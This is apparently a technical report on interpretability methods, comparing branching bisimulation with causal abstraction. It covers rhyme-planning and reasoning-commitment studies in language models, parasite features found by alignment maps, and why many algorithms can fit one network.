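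The network passes because none of its silent steps removes an option. At every layer, y is the only answer it can still give, so every hidden layer is an inert silent step. If two inputs lead to the same hidden state, that state matches both rows. The network still passes, because both inputs then get the same answer.

Stricter variants of branching bisimulation don't rule out this matching either. It satisfies the rooted version because the initial states match only each other, and the version with explicit divergence because neither system can take silent steps forever.

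By the same argument, any algorithm that reads an input, takes some silent steps and gives one answer is branching bisimilar to its own lookup table. If it agrees with the network on every input, their lookup tables are the same, so the algorithm and the network are branching bisimilar too. If it disagrees on some input, the algorithm and the network are not even trace equivalent. For these systems, branching bisimulation is therefore equivalent to input-output agreement. All three algorithms for the equality task pass the test for any network that solves the task without error.

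### The smallest equivalent system

If we merge all of a network's states that have the same remaining options, as van Glabbeek and Weijland do, only one state per answer remains, plus a start and an end. In a network that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, the thousands of hidden states merge into 59. In a network for the equality task, the hidden states merge into two, "will answer True" and "will answer False".

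This smallest system is the "black box" from *Research agenda*, which records only the eventual output. If only inputs and outputs are visible, the black box passes the branching bisimulation test, and simplifying a network as far as the test allows produces it.

*Branching time and orthogonal bisimulation equivalence* (Bergstra, Ponse and van der Zwaag, 2003) defines a stricter equivalence in which a series of silent steps may shrink but not vanish. A system with silent steps is then never equivalent to one without them, so no network with several hidden layers is equivalent to the table above. But a table that takes one silent step before each answer should still be equivalent to such a network, and it explains no more than the original table.

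Some networks apply the same layer repeatedly until a stopping condition holds, and for some inputs it might never hold. The black box would then have no output for those inputs, so *Research agenda* either restricts its framework to computations that always finish or gives the others a default output.

Plain branching bisimulation does not distinguish an endless silent run from a table row that stops without an answer. The version with explicit divergence, which van Glabbeek and colleagues study, does distinguish them, so the table needs a looping row to pass. This version also checks whether the network answers at all, but not how it finds its answer.

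### When weak and branching bisimulation coincide

Van Glabbeek and Weijland showed that weak and branching bisimulation coincide for two systems if one of them has no silent steps, even when the systems have choices.

Let s be a state of the system without silent steps, let t be a weakly bisimilar state of the other system, and suppose that s performs a and reaches s'. Weak bisimulation guarantees that t can respond like this:

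```
t ==> t1 --a--> t2 ==> t'        where s' matches t'
```

Branching bisimulation also requires s to match t1 and s' to match t2. The first requirement holds because s has no silent steps. When the other system moves silently from t to t1, the system at s can only respond by staying there, so s must match t1.

For the second, s must match the step from t1 to t2 by performing a and reaching some state s2 that matches t2. Since s2 can't move silently either, it still matches when the other system moves on to t'. Both s2 and s' therefore match t', so they are equivalent, and s' matches t2 as well.

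The result applies to most interpretable abstractions, which have no silent steps because their inventors label the steps they care about and leave out the rest. It also applies to an abstraction whose silent steps are all inert, since removing those steps gives an equivalent system without any. Branching bisimulation can therefore reject a description that weak bisimulation accepts only if the network and the description each contain a silent step that closes off an option.

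A network could contain such a step if we treated more than its inputs and answers as visible. We could label hidden states by what they encode, which depends on the mapping we choose, or we could count interventions as visible moves.

### Interventions as visible moves

In the diagram for causal abstraction, arrows represent interventions instead of the steps of a computation. We can also put both into one transition system, with silent arrows for the network's steps and visible arrows for the interventions an experimenter can make.

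The network now has options at each layer, in the same sense that a drinks machine has options before the customer presses a button. The lookup table no longer matches the network, because a table has no internal variable to set. The three algorithms for the equality task also no longer match one another, because they have different variables.

This example, constructed for this report, shows what branching bisimulation can detect in such a system. Networks P and Q each have two variables, u and w, and receive the same input. An experimenter may intervene at most once per run. In P, the experimenter can set u only at layer 1 and w only at layer 2. Q is the same except that the experimenter can also set w at layer 1, with the same effect on the answer as setting it at layer 2.

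```
Network P:   start --in--> L1
             L1 --set u--> U
             L1 --τ--> L2
             L2 --set w--> W
             L2 --out(y)--> end

Network Q:   the same arrows, plus
             L1 --set w--> W
```

From U and W, each network goes on to give whatever answer results from the change.

The two networks are weakly bisimilar. If someone sets w at layer 1 of Q, P can match this by moving silently to layer 2 and having w set there. All their other moves are the same.

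P and Q are not branching bisimilar. If they were, their states at layer 1, just after reading the input, would have to match. An experimenter can set w at layer 1 of Q, but P has to move silently to layer 2 before w can be set, so P's state at layer 2 would also have to match Q's state at layer 1. These two states don't match, because an experimenter can set u at layer 1 of Q but no longer at layer 2 of P. The processes τa + b and τa + a + b differ in the same way, with "set w" as a and "set u" as b.

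Interchange interventions wouldn't reveal the difference between the two networks, because a researcher who looks for u at layer 1 and w at layer 2 will find both variables in both networks, and each swap will have the same effect on the answer. Here, branching bisimulation adds to causal abstraction a condition on which variables one can set at the same moment.

### Mechanism or accident of depth

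One might object that the test is only detecting the layer at which w first appears, which seems like a detail of the wiring. That isn't quite right, because branching bisimulation ignores delays as long as nothing is lost in the meantime. Suppose we look more closely at the step from layer 1 to layer 2 and find an intermediate state, M, in which an experimenter can set either variable:

```
P in more detail:   L1 (u)        --τ-->  M (u or w)  --τ-->  L2 (w)
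Q in more detail:   L1 (u or w)   --τ-->  M (u or w)  --τ-->  L2 (w)
```

The brackets show what an experimenter can set in each state. The networks are now branching bisimilar. If someone sets w at layer 1 of Q, P can match this by moving silently to M, where w can be set. P no longer loses an option by moving, because u is still available at M. The step from L1 to M in P is inert even though w only becomes available after it, because P could already reach w silently from L1.

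So the test is sensitive to whether u disappears before w becomes available, not to depth itself. But the example also shows that the result can depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between steps. Two networks could count as different if researchers treat a transformer layer as one step, but as the same if they treat it as two.

The backward-moves result favours branching bisimulation, but van Glabbeek balances it with a property that only weak bisimulation has. Each system can be enlarged by adding a direct arrow from one state to another wherever a path of one visible step, with silent steps before or after it, already leads there. Every state except the start also gets a silent loop. Two systems are rooted weakly bisimilar exactly when their enlarged versions are strongly bisimilar. This procedure would add Q's extra arrow to P anyway, so from this point of view Q only makes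 explicit a possibility that P already had.

For most purposes, the difference between P and Q seems accidental rather than part of the mechanism. If u and w don't depend on each other, they can be computed in either order, and another training run might well have produced the other order. A researcher who can rewind a run can detect the difference but has little reason to care about it, because after reaching layer 2 of P they can still go back to layer 1 and set u.

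The difference between P and Q would matter to someone who has to act during a single run, such as the designer of a monitor that reads the hidden state and may correct one variable before the network answers. In Q, the monitor can compare both variables at layer 1 before choosing which to correct, if either. In P, it must decide whether to change u before w is available to read. Testing the monitor on an abstraction of Q would therefore mislead an engineer who then installed it in P.

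### Branching that comes from forgetting

Branches also appear when an abstraction leaves something out. For example, a description of a network for the equality task might record only whether the first pair matches. From the state "first pair matches", the next step could be True or False depending on the second pair, even though the network itself has only one possible next step.

Because of these arrows, the state "first pair matches" can't be branching bisimilar to any hidden state of the network. The network would have to be able to give either answer from such a state, but on the input (A, A, B, B), for example, it can only answer True. Any description that is branching bisimilar to a deterministic network must itself be deterministic, apart from inert steps. A description with extra branches can at most simulate the network.

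When an abstraction discards relevant details, *Research agenda* suggests replacing its single next state with a probability for each possible one. In the comments, Jenner expects that almost every abstraction people use for neural networks in practice will have this problem. The probabilities then depend on which inputs the network receives. For example, if all four objects are chosen at random from A, B and C, the second pair matches a third of the time, so the probability of True in the state "first pair matches" is 1/3. If the mix of inputs changes so that the second pair matches half the time, the probability rises to 1/2, even though the network hasn't changed.

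Even the moment at which the description branches depends on what it leaves out. Suppose an observer can see that an input has arrived but not which one, and compare two descriptions of the same network:

```
Keeps both truth values:   start --in--> agree      --True-->  end
                           start --in--> disagree   --False--> end

Keeps only the first:      start --in--> first known
                           first known --True-->  end
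                           first known --False--> end
```

The first description branches when the input arrives, and the second branches when the answer comes out. Like the two drinks machines that take a coin, they have the same traces but are not branching bisimilar. The network makes no decision at either moment, because its answer follows from the input, although someone could read the first drawing as showing an early decision and the second as showing a late one.

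### Sampling and hidden choices

When a language model generates text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and a separate procedure usually picks one at random. The model then processes the longer text, and the steps repeat. The model's layers are deterministic, so the computation branches only when the procedure picks a token. If the procedure always picks the most probable token, there is no branching, and a lookup table from prompts to texts is again branching bisimilar to the model.

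Many models also write reasoning before they answer, and a user may not see it, so a random choice can happen out of sight. Suppose a user asks two models to toss a coin. The first picks "heads" or "tails" at random in its hidden reasoning and then reports the result. The second has no hidden reasoning and picks the word when it reaches that point in its answer.

```
Commits first:          start --τ, 1/2--> H --"It's"--> H' --"heads"--> end
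                        start --τ, 1/2--> T --"It's"--> T' --"tails"--> end

Chooses as it writes:   start --"It's"--> S
                        S --"heads", 1/2--> end
                        S --"tails", 1/2--> end
```

Both models write "It's heads" half the time and "It's tails" the other half, so no one could tell them apart from statistics about their finished answers.

*Probabilistic bisimulation* can. It sorts states into classes of matching states and requires matching states to have the same probabilities of reaching each class:

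```
If s matches t, then for every action a and every class C,
P(s performs a and reaches C) = P(t performs a and reaches C).
```

After the word "It's", the possible states are these:

| State | Probability of "heads" | Probability of "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| H' | 1 | 0 |
| T' | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No two of them match. This basic definition gives silent steps no special treatment, but here we can count the hidden choice and the word "It's" as one step. That step takes the first model to H' or T' with probability 1/2 each, and takes the second model to S with certainty. So the models are not probabilistically bisimilar. (Computer scientists have also defined branching versions that allow silent steps. These differ in strictness, because some match individual states and others match whole probability distributions over states.)

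Someone who can copy a model's state, including its hidden reasoning, can easily test the distinction by stopping each model after "It's" and letting it continue ten times from that point. The first model gives the same word every time, while the second has a 1 in 512 chance of doing so.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses a related test, in which a model is asked to choose a secret word privately and host the game. After some guesses, the model is asked whether the secret is one particular word or another, and is also asked to reveal it. Consistent answers would suggest that the model had settled on a word. The paper argues that language agents need a private working memory for such tasks. Without hidden reasoning, a random choice can persist only in the visible text, because that text determines the model's hidden states.

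### What sampling leaves invisible

The lookup-table result still partly holds when tokens are sampled. Suppose two models have no hidden reasoning and assign the same next-token probabilities after every possible text. If we count their layers as silent steps and match their states whenever the text so far is the same, the models are probabilistically bisimilar. A table that lists the next-token probabilities after each text would be bisimilar to them too.

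One of these models might choose a rhyme at the start of a line and build the line around it, while the other chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end. If their probabilities are the same, the test doesn't distinguish them. Sampling creates branching points, but these don't show whether a model plans inside its layers, so researchers have had to intervene in the computation to find out.

### Rhymes before the line begins

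In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the planned word by promoting "like", which sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

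Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

The findings show that the model planned its rhyme, but not necessarily that it had committed to one word. Two candidate words were active at once, so the model could still have ended the line with either. If it had already chosen, one ending would have a probability close to 1 at the line break, and resampling the line would keep giving the same rhyme.

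Later studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, this changed the ending of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

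Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words had changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word again. The model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is universal in language models with 1 billion parameters or more.

Most of these models responded reliably only when the researchers changed the representation of the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of a plan, because that word determines the rhyme, and the change may make the model continue as if the first line had ended differently. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed strong effects at the line break.

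Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Under their definition, a model plans only if it represents a future word, and this representation both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They object to studies that infer planning because a future word can be read from the hidden states. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs but doesn't need to plan.

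The Qwen-3 models did show simple planning. When the text describes someone who handles financial records, features for "accountant" help the model write "an" rather than "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters got this right consistently. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that looking only at what the hidden states contain can be misleading. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. When they replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B was affected, switching to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases. The other models' rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line.

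Gemma-3-27B also provides a real example of an intervention that works only up to a certain layer. Replacing the hidden state at the last word was highly effective in early layers but much less effective after about layer 30, where replacing the one at the line break began to work instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads.

Whether the handoff removes an option depends on how we label the interventions. If we label them by position, the option of changing the rhyme at the last word largely disappears around layer 30. If the label is only "set the rhyme", much the same option exists before and after the handoff.

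### Commitment during written reasoning

In models that reason in writing, researchers can look for when the answer stops changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science.

The model's confidence usually jumped after a single sentence, called the *commitment boundary*. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in the Gemma model, and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Afterwards the models often kept questioning and rechecking their answers, but this hardly affected what they answered when their reasoning was cut off.

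If the reasoning is hidden from the user, its sentences are silent steps. The one at the boundary closes off options, and the later ones are close to inert. Before the boundary, the models sometimes had high confidence in one or more other answers and then dropped them.

Scalena and colleagues seem to overstate a little when they call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, they slightly altered some of the numbers in the reasoning. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it. But when they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so the later sentences can evidently still change the answer if they contain enough errors.

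Cutting off the reasoning also shows only what the model would answer at that moment. To find out whether other answers are still possible, one would have to let the model continue many times from the same point, as in the coin example. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) similarly tracks the model's preference among a fixed set of answers before it writes one. It adds up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings, so that a shift from one wording to another doesn't count as a change in preference.

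Some decisions seem to be made even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the hidden state along the direction the classifier had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a rapidly growing group of studies that decode answers from hidden states before the reasoning begins.

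Before it starts to reason, the model has processed only the prompt and hasn't sampled anything, so its hidden state is the same every time it receives that prompt. If that state already settles the decision, there is no branching point for that prompt, and the model will make the same decision every time it is restarted. If the state only makes one decision likely, some restarts will end in a different decision, and the branching point is in the sampled reasoning.

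## Which mappings between states are allowed?

When only inputs and answers are visible, a lookup table is branching bisimilar to the network it describes. One fix is to label each hidden state with what it encodes and make the labels visible too. In a network for the equality task, the labels might be the four objects in the first layer, the two truth values in the second and the answer in the third. Two systems are then branching bisimilar only if they also go through the same sequence of labels. Consecutive repeats of a label are ignored, so the network can keep one label for several layers while the algorithm stays in one state.

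This test looks much stricter. A lookup table fails it because it has no state labelled with two truth values, and the three algorithms for the equality task no longer match one another. But the network's labels come from an abstraction map α that someone has to choose, so the test's strictness may depend on that choice.

### Free labels

Suppose that every hidden layer keeps all the information about the input, so that each hidden state can come from only one input. Take any algorithm that gives the right answers and passes through k states between input and output, where k is no larger than the number of hidden layers. We can choose labels that make the algorithm pass:

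1. Divide the hidden layers into k consecutive blocks, one for each state of the algorithm.
2. For a hidden state h in block j, find the one input x that leads to it.
3. Let α(h) be the algorithm's j-th state on x, written aj(x).

With three hidden layers and an algorithm that has two states, this could give:

```
Network   h1(x) --τ--> h2(x) --τ--> h3(x) --out(y)--> end
α         a1(x)        a1(x)        a2(x)
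```

On every input, the labels on the network's hidden states now follow the algorithm's states in order, apart from repeats. Pairing each hidden state with its label gives a branching bisimulation, which can be checked much as for the lookup table. Two inputs may lead to the same algorithm state, but the algorithm then goes through the same later states on both, so the pairing stays consistent.

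All three algorithms for the equality task therefore pass again, as does one that first reverses the order of the four objects and then compares the pairs. All four would pass even for a network that copies the objects from layer to layer and compares them only in its final step, because α itself compares the objects in order to label a copy of them with two truth values. Apart from the answers, the test checks only that the network has enough layers.

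### Layers that discard information

If two inputs lead to the same hidden state, α has to give them the same label, so the derivation works only if the algorithm is also in the same state on both inputs by that point.

A network's first layer might keep only the two truth values. The inputs (A, A, B, C) and (C, C, A, B) then lead to the same hidden state. The left-equality algorithm is in the state "True, B, C" for the first input and "True, A, B" for the second, so no labelling can make it pass. The first-argument algorithm fails for the same reason, while the algorithm that computes both equalities passes. Jenner's black box, which holds only the eventual answer, also passes, because every hidden state determines the answer. With free labels, the test can therefore reject an algorithm for keeping information the network has lost, but not for dropping information the network keeps.

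Real networks may rarely map two different inputs to exactly the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through their trained equality network and found no two that shared a hidden state. They also proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states at every layer.

The differences can be tiny, though. Among inputs with the same two truth values, the closest pairs found were about 0.085 apart as inputs but only about 0.0003 apart in the third layer. The closest pairs with different truth values were still about 0.015 apart in that layer. So the network comes fairly close to discarding everything except the truth values, but an α with unlimited precision can still recover the rest.

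### Why interventions don't help

Causal abstraction might seem safer, because its maps also have to give the right results when a researcher swaps part of one run into another. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that this isn't enough if the alignment map φ can be any invertible function. It rests on five assumptions:

- One could number all the possible inputs. This is true of texts and digital images.
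- Every layer keeps different inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then a distributed abstraction of the network under some mapping φ. The theorem covers interventions that insert values from real runs, including runs that already contain such interventions.

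The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. It rewrites each ordinary hidden state as a list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole state. The number for "the first pair matches" therefore encodes the entire input, and α computes the truth value from it.

A swap produces a list with the source's code in one place and the base's code in the others. Ordinary runs never produce such a list, so φ can translate it back into any unused hidden state, and it is defined to use one from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Enough such states always exist, because a sufficiently small change to a hidden state leaves the answer the same.

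In the earlier swap with base (A, A, B, C) and source (A, B, C, C), the algorithm that computes both equalities predicts True. φ, which in effect contains a lookup table for interventions, maps the mixed list to a hidden state that makes the network answer True. For an algorithm that predicts False, a different φ would map the list to a state that makes the network answer False.

A stricter test would compare every later state, not just the final answer, with the algorithm's variables after each swap. The theorem also covers this test, since its proof shows that at every layer α gives the right values for these variables after any permitted swaps in earlier layers. The spare neurons make this possible by encoding what has happened so far. Later layers must then avoid merging distinct states, including the unusual ones that swaps create, so the second assumption has to hold in this stronger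 sense.

This also limits what branching bisimulation could add. With a free choice of maps, the wrong algorithms would still pass even if we labeled the hidden states, counted swaps as visible moves and checked every state along the way. The strongest form of causal abstraction also includes interventions with values that no run produces, which the theorem does not cover.

### Untrained networks with perfect scores

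A proof that φ exists doesn't show that anyone can find it in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to serve as φ, using the same procedure as distributed alignment search.

In the trained equality network, IIA with linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer, both for the two equalities together and for the left equality alone. This suggests that the truth values are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Conclusions about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on which maps researchers allow.

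The next experiment used networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that computes both equalities, where guessing gives about 50%.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was *indirect object identification*, as in the earlier sentence where John gives Mary a drink and the model has to supply "Mary". The candidate algorithm records in one variable whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then answers with the other name. Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ reached an IIA of nearly 100% throughout training.

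A random network can't do the task, so φ must be doing it. The hidden state still contains the names and their order, and φ learns from the algorithm's answers. The network only has to give different answers for the different hidden states φ selects.

These cases are easy to exclude by requiring agreement on ordinary runs as well as on swaps. Without a swap, the random networks give wrong answers, so they fail the plain output test and violate the theorem's fifth assumption. But this requirement doesn't help to choose among the algorithms for a network that does solve the task.

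The maps people can train are also weaker than the maps in the theorem. For the first-argument algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%. They think φ was too small to represent such a complicated function.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

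Several algorithms can fit the same network even when the maps are ordinary. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A search for circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network found 85. Each interpretation of a circuit treated its neurons as logic gates by splitting each neuron's activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1. An interpretation counted as consistent if it made a commuting diagram. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

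In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

These totals overstate the number of algorithms, because the same logic on different neurons counts as a separate explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there is little to test an interpretation against. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

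Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. If someone only wants to predict or control the network, several explanations may all be good enough. The totals are a problem mainly for the claim that passing these tests reveals *the* algorithm a network uses.

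### Restricting maps to linear ones

The most common answer is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. The justification is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode information along directions in the space of hidden states.

This restriction stops α from doing certain kinds of work. Suppose a layer merely copies two numbers, x1 and x2, and α has to label the state True if they are equal. A linear α can only calculate a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. Consider four cases:

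```
True:    (0, 0) and (1, 1)
False:   (0, 1) and (1, 0)
```

For any weights, the sums for the two True cases have the same total as the sums for the two False cases, so no threshold can separate the True sums from the False sums. No linear α can therefore compute equality from this layer unless the network has already done some of the comparison. With linear labels, our stricter bisimulation could distinguish a network that compares the objects early from one that copies them until the final step.

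For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the inference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

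There is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, in which case researchers who search only for linear mappings could reject the correct algorithm. They also can't use a method that assumes linear encoding to find out whether the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to make that assumption.

### Features that the network doesn't use

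Linear maps can also find variables that play no part in the computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The model is given an extra neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Because this neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves the same as the old one on every input.

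One false description of this model is that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. An alignment map can make this description pass a swap test by combining the inert neuron with the direction that controls the verb.

To see how, we can write a swap of one coordinate as a formula:

```
new state = base + (r · (source − base)) × w
```

The direction r determines what the swap reads from the two runs, and the direction w determines what it changes in the base run. With a linear map, r and w can differ as long as r · w = 1.

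Let the first number in each pair below be the inert neuron, and let the second be the model's verb direction, where negative means singular and positive means plural. The numbers are invented:

```
man = (−1, −3)        woman = (1, −3)
r = (1, 0)            w = (1, 2)

man, with gender from woman:   (−1, −3) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 1)
```

The swap reads gender and writes verb number, so the model now continues "The man" with "are". The connection between gender and verb number is entirely in the map, not in the model.

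Rotations are safer because they force r and w to be the same direction. In this example, a rotation can raise the second number by at most 1, to −2, so the verb stays singular. But if the second number started at −0.5 for both subjects, a 45-degree rotation would be enough to make the verb plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such features exist for both kinds of map under conditions that are stricter for rotations. Roughly, the inputs must form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction, and another direction must reliably control the output.

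They call the result a *parasite feature*. By their definition, an alignment map finds one when it links a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs by some property, to a *steering direction*, which changes the output, even though the two are causally independent in the network. They don't define "causally independent" formally, but they count the two directions as independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect how the steering direction controls the output.

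### Gendered verbs and carried ones

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models without adding neurons. Their maps were barely more flexible than rotations. Each one rotated the hidden state and then applied a linear map to only two of the coordinates.

The first task used the false rule about gender and verbs. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, swapping the subject's gender multiplied the odds of the verb form the rule predicts, relative to the other form, by about 17. With pure rotations, the factor was about 8. In GPT-2 Medium it was about 12 for both kinds of map, so rotations may be finding parasite features too. For comparison, swapping the subject's real grammatical number in a Pythia model gave a factor of about 74.

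That rule is implausible, but the second task concerns a variable that the benchmark *MIB* had treated as plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, perhaps by working out whether to carry a one. If so, when it computes 27 + 64, replacing its carry value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Pure rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the swap tests with high accuracy.

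Three observations suggest that it is a parasite feature:

- In the plane that the map selected, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For real grammatical number, the two directions could coincide.
- Removing the whole plane from the hidden state lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%.
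- The same method could make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible account of addition has a carry that is worth 7.

I find the last of these the most convincing.

Removing the plane is weaker evidence, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also point out that the model may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

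### Would a stricter test exclude them?

Checking ordinary runs is enough to reject the rule about gender, because the rule predicts "The woman next to the counter are" and the model writes "is". The proof for linear maps also requires the rule and the model to agree on ordinary runs. When base and source have the same gender, the proof shows only that the swap leaves the model's output unchanged, so the output matches the rule after the swap only if it matched before.

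The carry survives this check, because the schoolbook algorithm gives the right answer to every sum.

Matching intermediate states on ordinary runs doesn't exclude it either. The hidden state contains a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, so a linear α can label each state correctly whether or not the model uses that direction.

We could also inspect the states after a swap. In the invented example, the inert neuron ends up at 1, as it would for a woman, so the swapped layer looks right. A later layer might reveal the problem, because the inert neuron has no outgoing connections and any separate record of gender in later layers would still be masculine. This counts against the description only if gender is still one of its variables at that layer and we have fixed in advance how to read it there. If we can choose α's labels freely for states that never occur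 in ordinary runs, we can label this one feminine. In the addition algorithm, the step after the carry is already the answer, so there is no later variable to check.

Checking intermediate states can therefore expose some parasite features, but neither branching bisimulation nor causal abstraction guarantees this. Removing a feature instead tests whether the model needs it, which was more informative for the carry.

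Whether a parasite feature matters depends on the purpose. It can be used to lower Llama's sums by ten, but it misleads someone who wants to know how Llama adds.

### New inputs and simpler maps

Another reply is that a map should work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. The theorem's φ needs complete information about the network and its hidden states, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained φ for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low.

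How much this helps depends on how new the inputs are. Random language models got their perfect scores on new sentences, but the names in them were familiar. A map that has learned a general method can carry out the algorithm itself on any input. For example, an α that compares copied objects will compare unfamiliar ones just as well.

Parasite features can pass even a demanding version of this test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They fitted a map that made the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". On reviews made entirely of new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by about 37. The map generalises because the model represents the topic consistently, even though it doesn't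 use the topic to judge sentiment.

A third proposal is to penalise complicated maps. Training seems to reduce the complexity a map needs. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer φ worked from the start, while one- and two-layer versions became perfect only later. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who used *probes*, classifiers that read information from hidden states, faced the same problem and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never solved it.

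Preferring simpler explanations has a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron. A complexity penalty would also do little to rule out the false carry, whose map adds only a two-by-two matrix to a rotation.

A more promising check is to test what else the same kind of map can fit. If an eight-layer φ also scores 100% on an untrained network, its score on the trained one is little evidence of what training produced. If a map can also fit an algorithm in which a carry is worth 7, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries. The same control would work for a labelled bisimulation. Before accepting that a network passes through an algorithm's states, researchers could try the same class of labels on algorithms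 that nobody believes the network uses, such as the one that reverses the objects first, and count how many pass.

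## Parallel computation and causal dependence

All the neurons in a layer work on the same hidden state at once, so a network for the equality task can compare both pairs of objects in parallel. A labelled transition system can't show this directly, because each transition is labelled with only one action.

Let L stand for comparing the first pair and R for comparing the second, and suppose that an observer can see both. Concurrency theorists write L‖R when two actions run in parallel. To draw L‖R as an ordinary transition system, they include both orders:

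```
start --L--> left done  --R--> both done
start --R--> right done --L--> both done
```

The *interleaving law*, a‖b = ab + ba, also known as Milner's expansion law, treats running a and b in parallel as running them one after the other, in either order. *Computation and Concurrency* (Wang, 2024) contrasts it with an extended law that adds truly parallel execution as a third possibility.

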